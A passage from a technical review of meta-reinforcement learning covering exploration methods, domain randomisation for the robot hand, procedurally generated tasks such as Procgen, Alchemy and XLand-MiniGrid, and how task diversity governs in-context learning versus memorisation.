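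Existing agents often fail even to search thoroughly. In a maze task in *METTA* (2026), two earlier types of agent took largely overlapping paths in trials one, two, five and ten, as if they had learned little from earlier attempts. An agent with a longer-lasting memory searched widely at first and then headed more directly for the goal. Choosing each new test based on what is already known is harder still. *Alchemy* (2021) introduced a game that requires this skill because its hidden causal rules change each time. Two of the strongest agents of that time failed to learn the structure of the rules.

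### When early trials have to be sacrificed

Training can fail to find exploration even when the objective favours it. In the two-box example with two trials, an untrained agent that makes its second choice at random averages 0.55 in the second trial, whatever it saw in the first. Opening the unknown box first therefore loses it 0.1 with no gain later. Training pushes it toward the safe box, and it then gets no practice at using what the unknown box would reveal. An exploring agent has to make the right second choice more than 80% of the time to beat an agent that always takes the safe box.

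*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) showed that this trap can make RL² and its successors fail on very simple problems. One was a ten-armed bandit with 100 pulls, where the first arm always gave the same reward and the others had average rewards drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. When the first arm gave 0, RL² collected a total of 117.9. When it gave 0.5, RL² collected only 56.1, even though the first arm was better and the others were drawn the same way. In four of the five training runs, the agent pulled the first arm every time. The comparison is persuasive because the algorithm is the same and only the reward given up by exploring differs.

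Their remedy, First-Explore, trains two policies that share most of one network. The exploit policy learns from trials that equal or beat the best result so far. The explore policy learns from trials after which the exploit policy beats its previous best, regardless of the reward the explore policy itself earned. After training, the researchers test how many exploration trials give the highest total reward and use that number on new tasks. On the bandit with the 0.5 arm, First-Explore collected 127.7, slightly more than Thompson sampling's 123.3.

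The second problem was a dark room with eight hidden objects worth between −4 and 2. A new object was worth −1 on average. One in three had a positive value, averaging 1, so exploring increased total reward only if the agent could return to a good object more than three times. Over ten trials, First-Explore earned 2.0 and RL² earned 0.2, because RL² had learned to stay almost still. HyperX, a method with a novelty bonus that fades during training, earned −0.2. When the objects were worth between 0 and 2, RL² earned 7.2 and First-Explore earned 11.1.

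In the third, a maze with four trials, each of three goals had a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gave −1. A first visit to a goal is worth −0.4 on average, plus 0.3 for each remaining trial, because the agent can return to a goal that gave 1. The total is 0.5 in the first trial, 0.2 in the second and −0.1 in the third, so the agent should stop trying new goals by the third trial. The best possible average score is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.64. First-Explore reached 0.47, while RL² learned to spin on the spot and scored 0.

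Training on total reward doesn't always fail in this way. Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit also required the agent to give up immediate reward for information, and the agent learned to do so. One informative pull was enough, the later reward was large, and the entropy bonus kept the agent trying the informative arm early in training.

First-Explore's explore policy looks only one trial ahead, which can rule out a good long-term plan. Norman and Clune give the example of mapping a plain over four days, starting from the centre each morning. Spiralling outward is as good as any other plan on the first day, but it means crossing ground already mapped on later days. Mapping one quarter a day avoids this. The explore policy also ignores penalties, which could be dangerous for a physical robot.

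The choice of objective is still open. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two standard options, which are to count the reward from every trial or to allow some unscored trials and score the agent only afterwards. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) offers the second as an option for language-model agents that search for information. Designated exploration trials stay in the agent's context but earn zero reward, so the agent isn't penalized for a poor result in one of them.

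### Learning to explore and learning to use the result

Free trials remove the sacrifice but leave what Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem (*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, 2020). A robot cook gains nothing from finding the ingredients until it can cook with them, and it can't learn to cook until it finds them. If an agent early in training finds something useful but fails to use it, the low reward teaches it not to look there again.

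Their method, DREAM, breaks the circle by giving each training task an identification number.

1. An encoder turns the number into a short description of the task, and an exploitation policy learns to act well from that description. This needs no exploration. A penalty on the amount of information in the description removes details that don't help, such as the colour of the walls.
2. An exploration policy earns reward at each step for making the description easier to predict from what it has seen, minus a small cost for the time taken.
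3. On a new task the number is useless, so a decoder produces the description from the exploration trial, and the exploitation policy acts on it.

Liu and colleagues tested this on grid worlds where coloured buses led to unknown destinations. In one version, DREAM learned to consult a map that showed where the buses went and then take the right one. A variant of RL² that ignored reward from the exploration trial did no better than an agent that didn't explore at all, so ignoring that reward was not enough on its own. In a cooking task, the same variant earned 3.8 times less reward than DREAM. In a 3D world where a sign gave the colour of the correct object, only DREAM learned to walk round a barrier and read the sign. Across the benchmarks, DREAM's returns were 90% higher than those of the best earlier methods.

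Even perfect Thompson sampling does badly on the map task. It samples a set of destinations and follows the best policy for them, which never requires the map. Thompson sampling therefore never takes an action that is useful only for the information it provides.

DREAM depends on repeating the same numbered tasks during training. Norman and Clune object that an arbitrary number gives the exploitation policy no information about a task it has never seen, so the method may be poorly suited to training sets in which every task is new, such as those produced by procedural generation. Agents built on language models may have an easier start, because a pretrained model can often make some use of a clue before this training begins. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports that such agents learn to explore first and exploit afterwards.

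## Randomised simulators, generated levels and the kinds of variation that produce adaptation

Hidden variation gives an agent a reason to explore and remember. But a program that generates millions of tasks usually varies many things at once, and most of them are visible to the agent.

Suppose a robot has to push a puck so that it stops on a mark. The tasks differ in the colour of the table, the distance to the mark, and the friction between puck and table. Colour doesn't affect how hard the robot should push, so a good policy ignores it. Distance does affect it, but the robot can see the distance through its camera, and a good policy pushes harder when the mark is farther away. Friction also matters, but it isn't visible to the camera, so the robot has to learn about it by pushing the puck and seeing how far it slides.

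A puck that starts at speed *v* slides *v*²/(2*μg*) metres, where *μ* measures friction and *g* is 9.8. To stop at a mark 1 metre away, it must start at 2.0 metres per second on a slippery table with *μ* = 0.2, and at 2.8 on a rough one with *μ* = 0.4. A policy without memory has to use the same speed on both. At 2.4, the puck overshoots by 47 cm on the slippery table and stops 27 cm short on the rough one, on every trial. A policy with memory can push once at 2.4, see where the puck stops, and get every later push right.

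If only colour and distance varied, the best policy would do equally well on every trial, so training would not favour a policy that improves with experience.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalises the part about colour. It treats an observation as a function *o*(*x*, *e*) of relevant properties *x*, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones *e*, such as its texture. If the correct answer doesn't depend on *e*, training on many random values of *e* tends to make the network's answers independent of it too. When the current observation reveals *x*, the best action depends only on that observation, but when it doesn't, the agent faces the Bayesian problem that RL² training poses.

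Whether a property is ignorable, visible or hidden depends on the task and on the agent's senses. The layout of a maze is hidden from an agent inside it unless the agent also has a view from above. Friction would be ignorable if the robot could pick up the puck and put it on the mark.

### Randomising what the camera sees

Domain randomisation means varying a simulator at random during training so that the network will also work in the real world. No simulator matches reality exactly, but the hope is that a network trained on enough variation will handle reality as one more variant.

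Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single image, using mostly crude simulated pictures. For each picture, the simulator randomly chose a texture for every surface (a plain colour, gradient or check), changed the lights, moved the camera slightly and added up to ten distracting objects. The network's average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some of them in heavy clutter.

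Both the amount and the type of variation mattered a great deal. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply if the simulator used fewer than 1,000 textures. Leaving distracting objects out of training raised the error on cluttered real images from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. These results are good evidence that diversity can produce generalisation, but they don't test adaptation, because the network has no memory.

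### Randomising physics

A robot can't see friction or mass, so randomising a simulator's physics creates hidden variation. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes how researchers train a policy to maximise its average performance across many such simulators. The policy uses a recurrent network such as an LSTM, which is designed to hold information over many steps.

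The best-known case is OpenAI's robot hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the controller of a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation. Standard software works out which moves solve the cube, and the controller only carries them out. Each move is either a flip, which brings a different face to the top, or a rotation, which turns the top face by 90 degrees. The reward was 5 for each completed move and −20 for dropping the cube, with smaller rewards for progress towards the next goal.

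OpenAI's earlier work with the hand relied on engineers to choose how widely each physical parameter should vary. Akkaya and colleagues replaced this with automatic domain randomisation, which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Training starts in a single simulated environment, calibrated to the real robot. The range for each parameter, such as the size of the cube, friction or gravity, contains just one value.
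2. For most runs, the program draws every parameter at random from its current range, and the policy trains in the resulting environment.
3. In the remaining runs, the program picks one parameter and sets it to the top or bottom of its range, draws the others as usual, and records how many moves the policy completes.
4. Once it has enough records for that end of the range, it averages them. If the average reaches an upper threshold, the program extends the range at that end by a fixed step. If the average is at or below a lower threshold, the program pulls that end in. It then clears the records and starts collecting again.

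Akkaya and colleagues measure how broad the ranges are by averaging their logarithms over all *d* parameters:

breadth = (1/*d*) Σᵢ log(upperᵢ − lowerᵢ)

Doubling every range adds log 2, or about 0.69, to this number.

The first comparison between policies used a simpler task, turning a block to one target orientation after another. Each policy had ten runs on the real hand. A run ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets.

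| How the ranges were set | Breadth | Targets reached in simulation | Targets reached on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engineers | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, after 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatically, after 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatically, after 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, longest and largest run | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

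The three policies trained on automatic ranges for a stated time are snapshots of a single run, so those with broader ranges had also trained for longer. The fair comparison is between the 13.8-day snapshot and the policy trained on the engineers' ranges, because both had the same network, settings and training time. They scored similarly in simulation, but the snapshot did about five times better on the real hand. The breadth figures imply that its ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide as the engineers', by geometric mean.

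The engineers' ranges were out of date, though. An earlier policy trained with carefully tuned ranges had averaged 18.8 targets on the robot at the time, but only 4.0 after the hardware and simulator changed. So narrow ranges can work if someone tunes them to a particular robot. Training was also faster when the ranges widened gradually than when they were wide from the start, and it was slowest with the widest ranges.

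When trained without randomised images, the hand's vision network misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real photographs. Randomisation with ranges set by hand cut the real error to 7.8 degrees, and automatically set ranges cut it to 7.5. The network works from images taken at one moment and has no memory, so randomisation could only make it less sensitive to irrelevant details. The controller has a memory and must deal with physics it can't see, so it could also learn to adapt.

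### Signs that the hand adapts

Akkaya and colleagues hypothesised that a policy with memory would learn to work out the physics as it went along if it trained in too many environments to memorise a solution for each. They call this emergent meta-learning. To test for it, they timed every flip in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips each, and interfered after the 10th and 30th flips.

When undisturbed, the policy sped up over the first few flips and settled at about 4 seconds each, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than its first flip. It also failed most often early on.

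When the researchers wiped the policy's memory, flips slowed and then sped up again. The physics and the cube's position hadn't changed, so the policy must have been relying on stored information. The slowdown was smaller than at the start of a trial, and hardly any trials failed, probably because the hand already had a good grip on the cube.

When the researchers kept the policy's memory but randomly changed the simulated physics, flips again slowed and then sped up, but this time more trials failed. Outdated information seems to have done more harm than no information, which is what we would expect if the policy was acting on an estimate of the physics.

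Disabling a random joint caused a jump in failures, which then gradually declined. Performance never quite matched that of trials where the joint had been broken from the start. Earlier information in memory that the joint worked may have been hard to overwrite, or the policy may have had less experience with the broken joint.

The average times include only trials that reached all 50 flips. Trials in the hardest environments would fail early, so including them would be misleading: the average would fall because only the easier environments were left. The restriction also means that the times describe only successful trials.

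Wiping the controller's memory doesn't show what the memory contained. For example, the controller receives positions but not velocities, so it must estimate speeds from recent observations, and a wipe destroys those estimates too. Rebuilding them should take only a fraction of a second, however, whereas performance at the start of a trial kept improving for several flips.

Akkaya and colleagues found more direct evidence by training a small separate network to predict, from the LSTM's internal state, whether a physical parameter was above or below its average. At the start of a trial, its predictions were near chance. A few seconds later, they were correct more than 80% of the time for the cube's size, but only 50 to 60% of the time for its mass. The memory of the block-turning policy held more information about mass. That policy tossed the block around, so mass made more difference to how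 much force it should use. Hidden properties are worth learning only when they affect what to do, and these results fit that well.

The estimates were fairly rough. The separate network began with 3 bits of uncertainty about which of eight equal bands contained the cube's size. Within five seconds this fell by about 0.9 bits, leaving the network roughly as uncertain as if it were guessing among four bands. A better reading method might have extracted more information about the size.

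Akkaya and colleagues also compared block-turning policies with different breadths of training. The accuracy for size after 4.8 seconds was 68%, 75%, 79% and 83%, from the narrowest training to the broadest. This fits their hypothesis, but the broader policies had again trained for longer, which alone might improve the memory.

In the final test on the real robot, the hand started with a solved cube and had to carry out a scramble of 43 flips and rotations, which is as hard as solving a scrambled cube. The best policy had trained for months, and the project's cube training added up to about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In ten trials using a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces, this policy averaged 26.8 moves. It completed at least half the sequence in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%. With cameras alone, it averaged 12.8 moves, got halfway in 20% of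 trials and never finished. A policy trained with the engineers' ranges averaged 1.8 moves even with the sensors.

Success on the real hand doesn't by itself show adaptation, since the hand could also succeed with a single way of holding the cube that tolerated any physics. Some of the researchers' observations do suggest adaptation. The hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, and also after it had been stuck on a rotation for a while, when it might have "forgotten" how the cube moves during a flip. It could still make several moves wearing a rubber glove or with some of its fingers tied together. The researchers didn't measure any of these effects, so the evidence for adaptation comes mainly from the simulated tests.

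### Generated levels that the agent can see

A generated game level can look completely new and still hide very little from the agent. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each of the 16 games in the Procgen benchmark, then tested them on the full range of levels. Agents trained on few levels did far better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

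In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels, even though the agent practised each one less. The researchers attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which learning some levels helps the agent with others.

They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where finishing one level led to the next and a failure ended the run. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers tested them on levels in random order, their scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

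Procgen mostly measures zero-shot generalisation. Its games were designed to need very little memory, and most of what matters is on the screen. Letting agents see several recent frames at once made only a small difference. The test score also comes from one attempt at each level, so it doesn't show whether an agent that misjudged a level would do better on a second try. Several games have variants that require memory, but the standard results don't use them.

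A 2020 competition showed how far agents could get without adapting. Agents trained on 200 levels per game for 8 million steps and were tested on 1,000 randomly drawn levels (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*). On a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible score, the winning team reached 0.61 and the organisers' baseline 0.20. With unlimited training levels and the same number of steps, the baseline scored 0.37. The leading teams mostly improved the training algorithm and tuned its settings. Several also shifted or recoloured the images during training, which adds more variation that agents can ignore.

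*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) went much further with visible variation. It builds 2D physics tasks out of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one, but the same parts can form a walking robot, a pinball machine or a lunar lander. The researchers trained an agent on tens of millions of random tasks and tested it on hand-designed ones.

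The agent here receives a list of every object's properties, including its mass and friction, and the designers point out that this removes the need for memory. It is as if the robot in the puck example were given the value of *μ*.

The agent solved most of the small hand-designed levels and some of the medium ones at the first attempt, but progress on large ones was slow and uneven. One difficulty is that most random levels are either trivial or impossible. Matthews and colleagues therefore selected training levels by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never does. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) makes a related argument for regret-based curricula, that random sampling becomes less likely to find useful tasks as the space of tasks grows.

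Matthews and colleagues also gave the trained agent further practice on individual hard tasks. It learned them with much less experience than an agent trained from scratch needed, and solved some that such an agent couldn't learn. But this improvement came from changes to its weights. Kinetix is strong evidence that broad training helps with new tasks and with later learning, but it barely tests in-context adaptation.

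The surroundings can matter as well as the number of tasks. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) studied systematic generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, an agent that has learned to lift a ball and to find a hat should be able to lift the hat. After training, the agent in the study could carry out new instructions at the first attempt, though the researchers stress that it was far from fully systematic. They suggest that such generalisation may emerge when an agent learns in a rich environment instead of a simple, abstract one. Like the Procgen and Kinetix results, theirs concern an agent's immediate performance, and the instruction tells the agent what to do.

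### Generated rules that the agent has to discover

*Alchemy* introduces a game with hidden rules that change from one episode to the next. The player dips stones in potions to make them more valuable, then drops them into a cauldron to score points. The hidden rules, called the "chemistry", determine what each potion does and stay the same for the ten one-minute trials of an episode. There are 167,424 possible chemistries, but some regularities hold in all of them. For instance, red and green potions always have opposite effects, so a player who sees what one does can infer what the other will do. The game also varies the lighting, which the player can ignore, and the positions of the objects, which the player can see.

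The researchers tested two strong agents with memory, VMPO and IMPALA, and compared them with hand-programmed players. They also made a symbolic version of the game, with no 3D world to see or move around in.

| Player | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| Oracle, which knows the chemistry from the start | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer, which tracks every chemistry that fits what it has seen | 284.4 |
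| VMPO, 3D game | 156.2 |
| VMPO, symbolic game | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic, which tries potions at random until a stone reaches its top value | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, 3D game | 140.2 |

The ideal observer scored four points less than the oracle, so having to work out the chemistry barely lowers the score. Using it adds well over 100 points, but neither agent managed to do so. Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because VMPO trained for a billion episodes on the symbolic game, and each chemistry came up about 6,000 times on average.

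VMPO used about as many potions in the tenth trial as in the first, while the ideal observer used fewer. VMPO's actions had by accident produced enough information for a player able to interpret the results to identify the chemistry, but VMPO failed to use it. When the researchers fitted two models to its choices, the one that ignored the opposite effects of paired potions fit better.

To find out what VMPO was missing, the researchers gave it the chemistry as an extra input in the symbolic game, and its score rose almost to that of the ideal observer. A list of the chemistries still possible also helped a great deal, and the agent then used fewer potions in later trials. The most revealing experiment gave VMPO no extra information during the test, but in training required it to also predict how many stones and potions of each kind were present and which chemistry was in force. Its score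 on the symbolic game then approached the ideal observer's. Predicting the counts helped more than predicting the chemistry.

So the network was capable of adapting, but training on reward alone had not produced adaptation, as with the 50-armed bandits. Alchemy is a clear case of an agent failing to adapt despite a large incentive.

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) lets researchers study hidden rules with much less compute. It puts rules similar to those of DeepMind's XLand into a 2D grid and can run millions of steps per second. XLand itself isn't public, and training DeepMind's Adaptive Agent in it took five weeks.

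In one task, putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns them into a red circle, and the agent succeeds by putting the red circle next to a green circle. Putting the purple square next to a yellow circle makes the task impossible until the next trial. The agent isn't told these rules, and in the experiments it wasn't told the goal either, so it had to infer the goal from reward.

The generator works backwards from a goal. It adds rules that produce the objects the goal requires, then rules that produce the ingredients for those, and so on. Finally it adds misleading rules that use up necessary objects without making anything useful. Each object exists only once, so an agent that tries every combination will often ruin the trial. A limit on the number of steps also makes it hard to search from scratch every time. The best approach is to remember which combinations failed and avoid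 them.

Nikulin and colleagues trained an RL² agent with a simple recurrent network and gave it 25 trials on each of 4,096 test tasks. It did poorly, especially on the harder tasks. Like the Adaptive Agents Team, they focused on the 20th percentile, the score that four-fifths of tasks exceed, because easy tasks can keep an average high without much adaptation. They then trained the agent for a trillion steps on their most varied collection of tasks, which contains a million sets of rules. After about a million steps for each set of rules, the agent was still well short of the best possible performance.

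They also tested the agent on types of goal that were left out of training. The agent did much worse on these, even in the simplest set of tasks, where it didn't have to trigger any rules to make the objects it needed. The Bayesian account would predict this, since those goals were missing from the agent's prior.

The trillion-step result rules out lack of experience as this agent's only problem, but it doesn't show that the general method can't solve the tasks. The agent was a much simplified version of DeepMind's, and Nikulin and colleagues suggest that a Transformer might be a better network, at least for speed.

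### What researchers have done with these environments since

*A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports significant improvements on the symbolic version of Alchemy from a later agent that learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan by searching ahead.

*Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested several language models on a text version of Alchemy, with no extra training. The models, since replaced by newer ones, included Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7 and o4-mini. Some did better than a heuristic with no memory, but they had trouble improving from one trial to the next. Prompting them to summarise their observations at regular intervals produced improvement across trials, and some could then also recover after the rules changed without warning. Gemini 2.5 did best, while GPT-4o and o4-mini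 struggled most.

Most of the same models chose what to test almost as efficiently as possible on a simpler task, where they had to find which feature of an object earned a reward. Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the harder part for the models is integrating what they find over time. VMPO similarly produced the evidence it needed but didn't use it.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) also uses Alchemy, to study curiosity. A policy chooses which stone to dip in which potion, and its success depends on how well a model can then predict the results of other combinations. This measures the value of the information directly, regardless of whether the agent can use it to score points. The study, which included a version with a noisy stone, found that rewards for surprise work badly in noisy settings, while two alternative rewards remain effective.

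Procedural generation has also spread to machine-learning research tasks. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce DiscoGen, which generates research problems for AI agents, and cite the success of procedural generation in reinforcement learning as their motivation. A task might be to invent a better loss function (the error measure that training minimizes) for image classifiers. The agent has to find out what works best by experimenting on some datasets, and its final score comes from others that it never sees.

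Like the pool of XLand tasks, DiscoGen gets its size from combinations. For a field of research with *m* parts of an algorithm that the agent might have to redesign, *d* datasets and *b* versions of the basic code, the number of tasks is

6*b* × (2ᵐ − 1) × (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

The 6 comes from multiplying three ways of scoring by two kinds of starting code. The second factor is the number of ways to choose at least one part to redesign. The third is the number of ways to assign each dataset to experiments, the final test or neither, with at least one dataset for experiments and one for the final test. Three parts, four datasets and one version of the code give 2,100 tasks, and a fifth dataset raises this to 7,560. Across all its fields, DiscoGen has about 100 billion tasks, though many of them must be very similar.

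Goldie and colleagues used random DiscoGen tasks to improve the instructions given to a research agent. Instructions developed on a wider range of tasks worked better, even in research fields those tasks did not cover. The gain came from rewriting the instructions between tasks, so the experiment shows a benefit from diversity but does not test whether the agent improves within a task.

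## How much task diversity is needed, and when more of it hurts

A network trained on only a few tasks can rely on environment recognition, which fails on tasks it hasn't stored. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many training tasks a Transformer needs to learn a method that also works on new ones. They chose linear regression, which has no actions or rewards, because they could compare the network's answers with the best possible ones, given by exact formulas.

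### Lookup or regression

Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. An example consists of eight random inputs, **x**, and a target:

*y* = **w** · **x** + noise

The network sees up to 16 examples of the same task and must predict each target from the examples before it. Before training, the researchers drew *M* hidden lists from a bell curve and kept them fixed. Every training sequence used one of these lists with new inputs and noise. For the test, they drew new lists from the same bell curve.

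The best strategy for the training tasks is a kind of lookup. It averages the *M* stored lists, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far:

weight of **w**ᵢ ∝ exp(−(sum of squared errors of **w**ᵢ) / 2*σ*²)

Here *σ*² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. The best strategy for new tasks is ridge regression, which needs no stored lists and works from the examples alone:

estimate of **w** = (XᵀX + *σ*²I)⁻¹ Xᵀ**y**

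X contains the inputs seen so far, **y** contains their targets, and I is the identity matrix. The *σ*² term pulls the estimate towards zero, which matters most when there are few examples.

Suppose a regression has one input, the training tasks had slopes of −1 and 0.5, and a new task has a slope of 1.5. Every example has an input of 1 and, ignoring noise, a target of 1.5. After one example, lookup estimates 0.5, the closer of its two stored slopes, and further examples don't change that estimate. Ridge regression estimates 1.2 after one example, 1.41 after four and 1.48 after sixteen.

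Both strategies are Bayesian. Lookup's prior is the set of *M* training tasks, and ridge regression's is the whole bell curve. The training loss is computed only on the *M* tasks, so the Bayesian account implies that a perfectly trained network would use lookup however large *M* was.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved roughly like lookup and was close to optimal on those tasks but poor at new ones. With more tasks, its predictions began to depart from lookup and approach those of ridge regression. Lookup also gets closer to ridge regression as the stored lists fill the space, but the network needed far fewer tasks to get close.

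Raventós and colleagues looked for a threshold by giving the network more practice on the same *M* tasks. As expected, more practice favoured lookup with up to 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384). From 2¹⁵ tasks (32,768), it moved the network's predictions closer to ridge regression, even on the training tasks, where lookup would have given a lower loss. In the standard training run with 2¹⁵ tasks, each task came up about 3,900 times.

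The researchers also tested the network on tasks halfway between two training tasks. With 32 training tasks, it did no better than lookup. With 1,024, it beat lookup but did worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression. To check whether the network was still using lookup but storing the tasks imprecisely, the researchers blurred the stored lists by whatever amount worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this blurred lookup.

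The threshold depends on both the network and the problem. For a smaller network, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. It doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 inputs to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy. Making the smaller network deeper or wider raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger network can store more tasks before lookup becomes difficult.

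### Why the ability can fade

Below the threshold, a network may learn to solve new tasks and later lose the ability. In the smaller networks, predictions moved towards ridge regression early in training and then away from it. The training time before this turn grew as about *M*^0.47, where *M* is the number of training tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled it. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar split in a simplified model, where further training raises the error on new tasks if there are ten training tasks but lowers it if there are a hundred. Training error falls in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

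Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the fading as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Lookup predicts the training tasks better but is more complex, because it has to store all of them. They write the balance between the two strategies as

log(odds of lookup over the general method) = *γN*^(1−*α*) × Δ*L* − Δ*K*

*N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is lookup's advantage in accuracy on the training tasks, and Δ*K* is its extra complexity, suitably scaled. The constants *α* and *γ* come from fitting the formula to data. Early in training *N* is small, so complexity dominates and the network favours the general method. As *N* grows, the accuracy term catches up, and the two are equal when

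*N* = (Δ*K* / *γ*Δ*L*)^(1/(1−*α*))

Adding tasks raises Δ*K*, because the agent has more to store. It also shrinks Δ*L*, because a large enough sample of tasks closely approximates the whole distribution. Both changes delay the switch to lookup, and the exponent magnifies the delay. If *α* were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would make the general method last four times as long.

The formula has only three fitted constants, and it predicted where networks fell between the two strategies in three kinds of problem, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. Wider networks behaved as if the penalty for complexity were smaller, and they memorised more. The weakest part of the formula is its measure of complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing the code and data for each strategy with ordinary software, and the compressed size may be a poor guide to how hard a strategy is for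 a Transformer to implement.

Raventós and colleagues extended the smaller network's training fourfold without moving the threshold, and concluded that networks above it keep approaching the general method. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this, having found that even with many tasks their networks drifted slowly towards lookup. On their account, the threshold depends partly on how long the network is trained, though the shift to lookup could take infinitely long if the two strategies made nearly the same predictions.

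*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) offers a partial reconciliation, with two thresholds instead of one. Its tasks are Markov chains, random sequences of ten symbols in which the current symbol sets the probabilities for the next. A network can predict any such chain by counting which symbols followed the current one earlier in the sequence. It can also recognize a chain it has stored and use that chain's probabilities, which works with a shorter sequence but fails on new chains.

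With fewer than about 94 training chains, a two-layer Transformer only memorised. Between 94 and about 7,000, it learned the counting method, then gradually replaced it with memorised tables. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect the counting method to last indefinitely. They extrapolated the upper figure from how long the method lasted with fewer chains, so it is less certain than the lower one.

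The lower threshold seems to come from a race between two circuits, one that counts and one that memorises. At 94 chains, some of 64 training runs that differed only in their random starting weights soon learned to count, and others never did. When the researchers slowed learning in the counting circuit, the threshold about doubled. When they made memorising easier by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. So the number of tasks needed depends partly on how easily the network can tell them apart and store them.

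Gibson and colleagues also found direct evidence of recognition inside the memorising networks. These networks average their evidence about a sequence into a single internal vector. When the researchers replaced one chain's vector with another's, the network predicted symbols according to the second chain's table, even though its input was still the first chain's sequence.

### Recognising an environment and learning one

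In *Context and Diversity Matter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction to world models, networks that predict what an agent will observe next. Environment recognition corresponds to lookup, and environment learning corresponds to ridge regression.

In environment recognition, the weights contain a separate model of every training environment *e*, and the context only helps to choose among them:

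*p*(next | now, context) = Σₑ *p*(*e* | now, context) × *p*ₑ(next | now)

"Now" covers the current situation and the action the agent takes, and "next" is the observation that follows. In environment learning, the prediction comes from the context itself:

*p*(next | now, context) = *p*(now, next | context) / *p*(now | context)

If the context shows an agent pushing the same door 20 times and the door opening 15 times, the predicted chance that it opens on the next push is 15/20, or 0.75. This prediction doesn't require having seen the building before.

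Wang, Chen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error of each mechanism in an environment that was not in training. They measure error by total variation, the largest difference between the predicted and true probability of any event. For a context of *T* steps,

recognition error ≤ min[*α*(|*E*| − 1) / (3√*T*), *D*] + *B*

learning error ≤ √(2|*O*||*S*||*A*| log(4|*O*|/*δ*)) / √*T*

|*E*| is the number of training environments, and *D* is the largest difference between any two of them. *B* is the error that remains if the network picks the training environment most like the new one. |*O*|, |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions. The factor *α* (unrelated to the constant in the formula for fading) is at least 1, and is large when two environments are nearly identical but differ sharply in a few places. The second bound holds with probability 1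 − *δ* once the context is long enough.

The first part of the recognition bound comes from the risk of picking the wrong environment. That risk falls exponentially as the context grows, and it falls fastest for environments that are easy to tell apart. Environments that are hard to tell apart cause less harm when confused. The worst case is therefore an environment of intermediate difficulty, where the error shrinks as 1/√*T*, and the proof adds up this worst case over all |*E*| − 1 wrong choices. *B* doesn't shrink with *T*, because a longer context can't add a missing environment to the weights, so recognition has an error floor in a new environment.

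The learning bound, by contrast, keeps falling toward zero as the context grows. A context of *T* steps, spread evenly, contains each state-action pair about *T*/(|*S*||*A*|) times. The error of an estimated frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much context halves the bound.

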